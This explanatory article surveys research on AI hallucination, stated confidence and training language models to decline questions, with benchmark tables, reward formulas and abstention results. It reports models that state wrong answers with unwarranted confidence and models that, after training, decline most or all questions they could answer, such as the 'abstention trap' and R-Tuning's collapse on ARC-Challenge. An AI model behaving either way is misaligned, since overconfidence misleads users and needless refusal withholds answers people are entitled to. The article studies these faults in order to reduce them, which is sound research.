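# Uncertainty measures AI assistants can use before their stated confidence is reliable

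## What are these measures, and why is stated confidence not enough yet?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers piece by piece. They answer most questions in the same fluent, assured prose, and some of the answers are false. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, without a warning that it may be wrong. Ideally, the assistant would say how likely each answer is to be right, in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a percentage. This is the model's stated confidence, and verbal calibration is how closely it matches how often the model is right. Models are still unevenly calibrated. In the meantime, developers can use four partial measures: training the model to decline questions it lacks the information to answer, retrieving and citing sources, marking claims that the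 system cannot verify, and showing a confidence score only in domains where someone has tested it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the fifth word of the seventh chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The assistant answers from memory with a plausible but wrong word. This is a hallucination because the assistant gives no hint that it is guessing. The example comes from *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which includes such questions because nobody can guess the answer by elimination.

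If the assistant were trained to abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or otherwise giving no answer, it would decline. How readily it declines depends on its correctness threshold, which is how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it is worth the risk of an error. The user loses nothing in this case, but across many questions, declining lowers coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers, and withholds some answers that would have been right.

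Retrieval means looking up documents when a question is asked and answering from them. If the assistant finds the text of the novel, it can count to the fifth word and cite the page. The answer then needs citation support, meaning that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. A working link to a plot summary would be on topic but wouldn't support the answer, because the summary wouldn't show the fifth word.

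A claim flag keeps the whole answer and marks the one statement the system could not confirm. This is more useful in a long reply. If the user had asked for an account of the whole chapter, the flag would mark only the quoted opening.

A domain-restricted confidence score appears only for a defined type of question on which someone has checked it against known outcomes. For example, a developer who had tested the assistant on several hundred word-recall questions could show "30%" next to its answer to such a question, but without that testing would show no figure.

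### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. But a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence can't help a user tell which 40 answers in a hundred to discard. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case to explain why it reports two measures rather than one.

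The 60% model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always gives 60% scores exactly 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

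Poor discrimination is the harder of the two faults to repair from outside. If a model ranks its answers well but gives figures that are too high, a developer can collect outcomes and replace each figure with the success rate observed at that level. But this kind of correction can't separate two answers that have the same figure. Declining and flagging also need this separation, since the system has to pick the right answers to withhold or mark. The signal also has to affect what the model writes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that otherwise a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors.

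The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each answer, take the stated probability $p$, subtract the outcome $y$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), square the difference, and average:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. If a model states confidence $p$ in an answer whose true chance of being right is $q$, its expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. The model therefore cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

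Someone who guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. The model that always gives 60% scores 0.24, which is worse, even though it is right more than twice as often. "Worse than guessing" can sound more damning than it is, because this scale measures the confidence figures and the accuracy together.

### A percentage on request

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, around this score. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, fifty in each of four categories. Some need spatial reasoning (where is the marble after someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom?), some need precise arithmetic, and some ask for a particular word from a well-known text. The last fifty are unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The first author wrote all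 the questions by hand, without help from a language model. Each prompt asks for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the test three times each, and one human volunteer took it once, with internet access and one minute per question. A refusal counted as a random answer at 25%, so that models could not improve their scores by dodging the hard questions.

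Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. The human scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than calibrated guessing, which would score 0.1875. The last column of the table below, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each test-taker would have earned by stating the same confidence, equal to its own accuracy, on every question.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with one flat figure |
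|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

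The best models score clearly better than they would by giving every answer the same confidence, so their percentages do separate good answers from bad ones. The volunteer improved on a constant figure by more. The two leading models matched the volunteer's overall score partly by being right more often, while the volunteer's score owed more to well-chosen confidence figures. Results from a single volunteer with a browser may overstate or understate how well people do. Five models scored below the guessing line, but only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far below it. Its users would have done much better to ignore its percentages and assume 55% for every answer.

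Calibration in this test improved with model size within each generation, and GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting against 0.117 at the standard one. Release date was a poor guide to calibration, since Flash-Lite was among the newest Google models tested. The good scores should be discounted a little because a quarter of the questions are unknowable by design, and the models tended to fall back on 25% for those. Recognising that a question about a kiosk in Madrid is unknowable is probably easier than noticing a mistake in one's own arithmetic. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to long answers or to conversations of several turns.

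Both winners have successors, but the developers' own documents do not show how reliable the successors' stated confidence is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 grades answers to factual questions, without web access, as correct, incorrect or abstained. The model's net score, correct minus incorrect, is 0.57. The section on factual hallucinations gives no figure for stated confidence, and neither does the equivalent section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports fewer factual errors than the previous model made on conversations that users had flagged. Scale AI does compute a calibration error from models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, but its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy.

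In the most informative test of a newer model, the model was overconfident on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then to state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's mean stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine of them (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time.

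Yet the AUROC was 0.714, though this figure is rough because the model solved only nine problems. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Its stated confidence ranked the problems usefully but was far too high, which is the opposite fault to that of the model that always gives 60%. Two features of the design make the inflation look worse than it might on ordinary questions. The model made its forecasts before attempting the problems, whereas ConfidenceBench asked about an answer already chosen, and selecting only problems with high forecasts tends to select overestimates.

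### The wording nobody asked for

People rarely ask an assistant for a percentage. They usually see only whether it writes "I think" or simply states the answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that wording indicates whether an answer is right. Five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) answered 142 factual questions, and two raters coded every answer as hedged, qualified or assertive, with a plain statement counting as qualified. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging gave some information about correctness. But 40.2% of the unhedged answers were still wrong. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

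The models in the same study also received each question with its subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of these, and coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Hedging on wrong answers barely changed. The models named the subject they had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

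These numbers are tentative because the instructions asked for concise answers, which may discourage hedging, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting. The raters also agreed only moderately when they first coded the wording, and they re-scored that column after rereading the definitions. Fixing these problems seems unlikely to turn 0.56 into a good signal.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, on mathematics, science, law and multi-step reasoning. It examined whether the wording of each step matches the model's own internal signals, a narrower question than whether the wording matches the truth. A second model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence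 from the network's internal activations, from the probabilities it gave to each word fragment, and from how often fresh continuations agreed with the original step. The more closely a step's decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence, the more faithful the step is.

They found that training a model to reason does not by itself improve the match. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express uncertainty more faithfully largely failed on reasoning models. In their results, a small DeepSeek reasoning model sounded about equally decisive on Humanity's Last Exam (0.680), where it got 6.3% of answers right, and on a set of legal questions (0.666), where it got 76.2% right. The decisiveness scores describe the reasoning steps, which users may or may not see, and not the final answers.

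The three estimates of internal confidence also disagreed. For the model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, they averaged 0.820, 0.607 and 0.700, so whether its wording counts as faithful depends partly on which estimate is used. Even wording that perfectly matched internal confidence would leave some hallucinations in place. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) shows a very small model whose repeated attempts at a mathematics problem all give the same wrong answer, so wording that faithfully reflected that agreement would express confidence in a wrong answer.

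Stated confidence can also become less reliable during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models a question and then sent a persuasive message urging them to reconsider. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. On trivia questions, the error in stated confidence rose from 22.0 to 41.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B after that one message, and from 43.6 to 58.2 for Qwen2.5 7B. The error for Gemma 2 9B changed much less, and on one question set it fell slightly. These are old models, and larger ones may be less affected, but confidence that is well calibrated on single questions might not stay so in the second reply.

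### Training the percentage itself

The strongest evidence that this is fixable comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to make better answers more likely. A correct answer with stated confidence $p$ earned $2p - p^2$, and a wrong one earned $-p^2$. Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer 35.8% confidence would produce a Brier score of about 0.230, so the trained model had become better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones and had not merely lowered all its confidence figures. The share of its errors stated with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

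Wang and colleagues had less success with an algebraically equivalent reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. They attribute this to how models state confidence before training. The three small models they examined gave a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of answers, including wrong ones. This kind of reinforcement learning learns only from the model's own outputs, and they prove that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model uses it. Low values are therefore hardly ever reinforced. Instead, the model redistributes its answers among a few high values until its average confidence matches its accuracy, which is a partial version of the model that always gives 60%. On a harder mathematics test, its success rate dropped by 39.1% but its mean confidence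 dropped by only 9.7%.

They also propose fixing this by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. It is unclear why the same reward worked well for Guo and colleagues without that step. The question sets and starting models differed, and either difference could matter.

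Training can also change the wording in the body of a response, though it has been less successful so far. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning wherever a step looked unreliable. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%.

Verbal calibration is therefore partly solved. The best models are largely well calibrated when asked for a percentage on a multiple-choice question in a single exchange, and the training results suggest that weaker models can improve a good deal. Getting models to word their confidence reliably in long, open answers, without being asked, is still unsolved. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, since Sadi and colleagues studied short answers, Gani and colleagues scored reasoning steps, and both worked with open-weight models. But hedging was a weak signal even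 in short answers, and long answers are harder. If two of an answer's twenty claims are false, a single well-calibrated percentage at the end would not show the reader which two.

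## How can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

A low-knowledge question is one whose answer appeared too rarely in training for the model to recall, and which the model cannot work out from anything else it learned. Birthdays are the standard example, because a model that never saw a person's birthday cannot infer it from their name and can only guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that such questions set a minimum error rate for a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. This minimum is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

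The number of facts seen once indicates how many facts the model has never seen. If a fifth of the people's birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model could memorise the facts it saw once, but its errors would then fall on other facts. If it guesses a birthday for a new name, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

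The full bound has three corrections. Let $s$ be the share of training examples that are single-occurrence facts, $N$ the number of training examples, and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration in a narrow sense, as the gap between the probability the model puts on its likelier responses and how often those responses occur in the training text. It does not involve stated confidence. For birthdays, $m$ is 364 and the first correction is about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the second is about 1.5 points, so a 20% single-occurrence share gives a lower bound of about 18% for a calibrated model. With one million examples, the lower bound is below 8%.

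The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the correct answers follow no pattern, and that the questions come from the same mix as the training text. The proof does not explain every hallucination. For example, models often invent book and article references even though most publications are mentioned many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

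The term $\delta$ also shows how a developer can get below the floor. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, and it would also be a badly miscalibrated predictor of text. Further training can therefore reduce hallucinations by teaching the model to decline where ordinary text would contain an answer.

### The answering rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

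$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,L = p\,(1+L) - L$$

This is above zero, and so better than declining, only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, then at $L = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. At $L = 3$ the threshold is 75%, and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. The model should therefore answer in the first case and decline in the second, even though its knowledge is the same in both.

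At $L = 0$ the threshold is zero, so any guess is at least as good as declining. Most tests and much training score a model this way, giving one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". No single value of $L$ suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

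The simplest way to apply the rule is to tell the model the penalty for an error and let it decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with ten models on graduate-level science questions, school arithmetic problems, and Humanity's Last Exam. The models still answered almost every question when the penalty was raised to 100, where the rule allows an answer only above 99% confidence. Their stated confidence also stayed flat as the penalty rose, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The fault was in how the models decided whether to answer, and an added instruction to use their stated confidence in that decision made almost no difference.

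The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5 mini's average score (scaled to the size of the penalty) rose from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Their stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 88.8% on these questions, with a calibration error of about 50 points.

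Other researchers have found models more responsive. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models declined more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) announced payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and +0.4 for "I don't know", which puts the threshold at 70%. They also asked for a confidence figure and added five short principles about honesty. On PopQA, a set of questions that leans towards obscure facts, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56.4%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. A model that followed the 70% threshold would have had an error rate below 30%, so GPT-5 mini still answered too often.

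The effect of a prompt is also hard to predict. When Zong and colleagues used only a plain instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70.4% of questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29.0% and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

Part of the explanation may be how models decide whether to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open-weight models just before they wrote the first word of a response. They compared the model's highest score for an opening such as "The answer is" with its highest score for one such as "I don't know". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the answering score was still higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The decision depended on a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. Those that promote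 answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier based on these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own.

Many of these questions had no definite answer or were missing a necessary document, so they differ from low-knowledge questions, which have an answer that the model lacks. Still, the result suggests that a model often contains the information it needs to decline, and that training has to change how the model uses it.

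### Fine-tuning on examples

The older approach is to train the model on examples of declining to answer. R-Tuning, published in 2024, is the best-known version. The developer asks the model many questions with known answers and finds the ones it gets wrong or answers inconsistently. The developer then replaces the correct answers to those questions with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model, training it further to reproduce the responses in the altered set.

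R-Tuning reduces wrong answers, but it also reduces correct ones. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, reran it on Llama 3.1 8B with Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. The loss of correct answers was much larger on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of a type absent from the training. The model got 81.7% of those questions right before fine-tuning. Afterward it got 10.3% right and declined to answer 87.8%. One likely reason is that the labels record what the model could answer on one set of questions before training, and the model can learn to say that it does not know without learning when that is true.

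Fine-tuning can also have too little effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes tests on search agents, models that look things up over several steps before answering. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the fine-tuning examples ended in a refusal, the agents refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the time, respectively. Tripling the share of refusals in the data left the refusal rate almost unchanged, while accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.5%.

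### Three-way rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a model to decline when declining scores better than answering. In the usual algorithm, GRPO, the model responds to each question several times, a grader scores each response, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at 50%, because an answer with probability $p$ of being correct scores $2p - 1$ on average, which is above 0 only when $p$ is above 50%.

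A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for declining. If that reward is $r$, answering is better only when $2p - 1 > r$, so the threshold is $(1+r)/2$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four values of $r$ with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The percentages in the table are out of all questions, and the thresholds are calculated from the formula.

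| Reward for declining | Threshold | Qwen 3 4B: correct / wrong / declined | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 67.5 / 32.5 / – | 46.8 / 53.2 / – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

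At a reward of −0.5 for declining, the threshold equals the success rate of a blind guess among four options, so declining is never better than guessing, and neither model declined. At 0.3, Qwen's errors fell by 22.2 percentage points and its correct answers by 19.5, so it lost nearly one correct answer for each error avoided. Declining at random would have lost about two, since the untrained model was right two times in three, so Qwen had learned to some extent to pick out its weaker answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

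On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training failed in the opposite direction. Granite's accuracy rose, but afterwards it never said "I don't know". It had said so on only 0.03% of the problems before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no refusals to strengthen. Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Errors then fell from 54.0% to 26.0% of the problems, but correct answers also fell, from 46.0% to 35.0%.

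### Collapse into always declining

In its last row, Granite declined every question. Gao and colleagues call this common failure the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only errors and refusals. If six of eight responses are wrong and two decline, the average reward is −0.75. Declining scores above the average, so training reinforces it, even if the model would have found the right answer on a ninth attempt. Once all eight responses decline, every reward equals the average and the model stops learning.

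Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why the usual safeguard, a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, does not stop it from learning to abstain too much. If the model answers with probability $a$, the reward signal and the pull of the penalty are both multiplied by $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both forces fade as the model stops answering. The average reward still climbs from below zero towards zero, which looks like improvement on the training curve. In a test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve.

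They prove that this collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, the questions share network parameters so that training on one affects the others, and declining is one of the actions the model learns to choose. The first condition closely fits the results of Jha and colleagues. Granite's accuracy before training (46.8%) was below the 50% and 65% thresholds, and the model declined to answer most or all questions at both. Qwen's accuracy (67.5%) was above both thresholds, and it kept answering.

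GRPO adds another distortion by dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. When at most one response in a group is an answer, this division keeps the sign of that answer's reward but removes the effect of the penalty's size. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would then in effect be training for a threshold of 50%.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of repair. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the quantity that training maximises. In their scoring, a correct answer earns 1, declining earns $c$ and an error earns 0, which makes $c$ the correctness threshold. Instead of maximising the average reward, they maximise

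$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{correct}) + c\,\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as correct answers become rarer, so the pressure to answer doesn't fade. The researchers trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own value of $c$ and its own sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. It avoided about 23 errors for each correct answer lost. The high initial error rate explains only part of this, since declining at random would have avoided about four errors for each correct answer lost. Mathematics may also suit the method, because a model can notice mistakes in its working but cannot check a birthday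 it only partly remembers.

Che and colleagues instead remove declining from training. The model must always answer and state its confidence, with much the same reward that Guo and colleagues used, and the developer applies the confidence threshold for declining only after training. This approach addresses verbal calibration and declining at once. In Che and colleagues' experiments, it raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. Arora and colleagues compared their method with this kind of training on two small Qwen models, and their method gave more correct answers and fewer errors.

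### Estimating what the model knows during training

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, bases the reward for each question on whether the model appears to know the answer. The model produces a group of responses to the question. If at least one is correct, the method treats the question as within the model's knowledge, so a correct answer earns +1 and an error or refusal earns −1. If none is correct, a refusal earns +1 and an error −1. KARL repeats this test throughout training, so its estimate of what the model knows changes as the model learns, whereas R-Tuning's labels are fixed at the start.

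Early in training, the KARL reward alone would still push the model to refuse to answer, so the training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group containing only errors and refusals provides no training signal. In the second, all questions use the KARL reward, which trains the model to refuse questions it still persistently gets wrong. When the first stage used only the simpler reward, the model stopped refusing entirely and never relearned to do so.

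Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not used in training. All figures are percentages of all questions.

| Training | Natural Questions: correct / wrong / declined | BioASQ: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 |
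| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 |

KARL cut errors on Natural Questions by more than two thirds and raised correct answers by 4 points. The gain was smaller with Qwen 2.5 7B, where errors fell from 44.5% to 24.2% and correct answers rose from 23.0% to 26.3%.

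KARL's caution reduced its share of correct answers. The same model, trained only to be right, reached 56.3% correct, 13.6 points higher than KARL (last row of the table). Some of KARL's improvement over the untrained model comes from better recall rather than from declining to answer.

KARL's test of what the model knows is also lenient, because one correct answer in a group of attempts is enough to pass. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time would pass in 57% of groups of eight. In those groups, training would discourage the model from declining, although a 10% chance is far below any threshold that a careful user would choose. Pan and colleagues instead measure the share of correct answers in each group and adjust the incentive to decline in proportion. Their method improved only slightly on the plain three-way reward. It did better on 17 of 31 sets of questions in AbstentionBench,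 a collection of tests of when models should decline, and the figures come from a single training run.

### Deciding outside the model

All these methods change both how well the model answers and how well it chooses what to decline. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. It first compared TruthRL with the untrained model plus an outside filter, which sampled several answers to each question and withheld answers where the samples agreed least in meaning. When both systems answered the same share of questions, the untrained model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter declined. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly, as it was no better at choosing what to decline.

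One method is to train the model only to be accurate and leave declining to a separate confidence estimator. The best version of the estimator is a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations and learns from graded examples to predict whether an answer is right. The developer sets the score below which the system declines to answer, and can change it without retraining the model.

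They tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), matching the share of questions answered by the rival method in each comparison. The average error rate among the answers given was 20.9%, against 29.0% for R-Tuning. It was 22.6% against 32.0% for UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method, and about 26.0% against 27.4% for TruthRL. The small lead over TruthRL comes from the one reasoning model, Qwen 3 8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points.

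The outside filter's clearer advantage is that it lets a developer choose a particular balance between coverage and errors more easily than retraining does. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for declining, coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, similar changes to the reward took Granite from declining nothing to declining everything.

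A second October study supports the same conclusion. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 14B with reinforcement learning twelve times, using different settings, and found no consistent gain from any of the changes they tested. They also trained a separate selector to judge the original model's answers. On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. But an outside filter adds a scoring step for each answer, and both the probe and the selector needed graded examples to learn from.

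### New kinds of question

Users will ask questions unlike those in a model's training, and the model has to decline well on those too. KARL has the most encouraging results on such questions. With it, Llama's correct answers changed by less than 4 points on three sets of questions that it had not trained on, and its errors fell on all three. With the plain three-way reward, its correct answers fell by 16.8 points on BioASQ. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that when a model learns to decline through fine-tuning, the skill carries over poorly to new domains, and that later fine-tuning for other purposes can erode it. A developer would therefore need to test for it again after each update.

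Keeping the decision outside the model does not solve this problem. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated a selector on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It answered only 9.5% of them, and 43.0% of those answers were wrong. At the thresholds they had set, 65% and 85%, the selector scored worse than declining every question. Their automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, but fixing the cases found in a partial human review did not raise the average score above zero. The selector still ranked answers fairly well on the new questions, with an AUROC of 0.787, so the larger fault was that its scores did not match the actual success rate. A developer could correct that with graded examples from the new domain, but would first have to know that users were asking questions from it.

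Most of the models in these training studies have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading assistants have. Nearly all of the questions have one short answer that a program can check. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is poorly suited to long answers, which may be mostly right, so that declining would withhold the correct parts along with the false ones.

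## How many correct answers are lost when a model declines?

A system that declines to answer below a certain confidence level treats all answers with the same confidence alike. If it withholds 100 answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, it avoids about 20 errors and loses about 80 correct answers. Good calibration makes these numbers predictable, but the system can lose fewer correct answers per error avoided only if its confidence scores discriminate better between right and wrong answers.

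### A simulation of the cost

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers are lost when a model declines. They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Correct answers tended to score high and wrong ones low, but the two ranges overlapped, as they do in real models. The researchers then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so miscalibration could not explain any of the loss. The scores separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

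To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, compared with 80% if it had declined at random. At an AUROC of 0.85 it withheld about 28% of its correct answers, and the share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above.

A short calculation gives nearly the same result. In the distributions they used, the share of correct answers scoring below a cut-off $t$ is $t^{1.8}$, and the share of wrong answers scoring above it is $(1-t)^{1.3}$. Errors fall to 5% of questions when

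$$0.25\,(1-t)^{1.3} = 0.05$$

which gives $t \approx 0.71$ (the match with the AUROC is a coincidence). The share of correct answers below that cut-off is $0.71^{1.8}$, or about 54%.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A user sees only the answers, and about 12% of those would still be wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 questions. Its last two rows apply the same distributions to a stricter target, which limits the share of given answers that are wrong.

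| Target | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer everything) | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| Errors at 5% of all questions | 360 | 50 | 590 | 52% |
| Errors at 10% of answers given | 188 | 21 | 791 | 75% |
| Errors at 5% of answers given | 20 | 1 | 979 | 97% |

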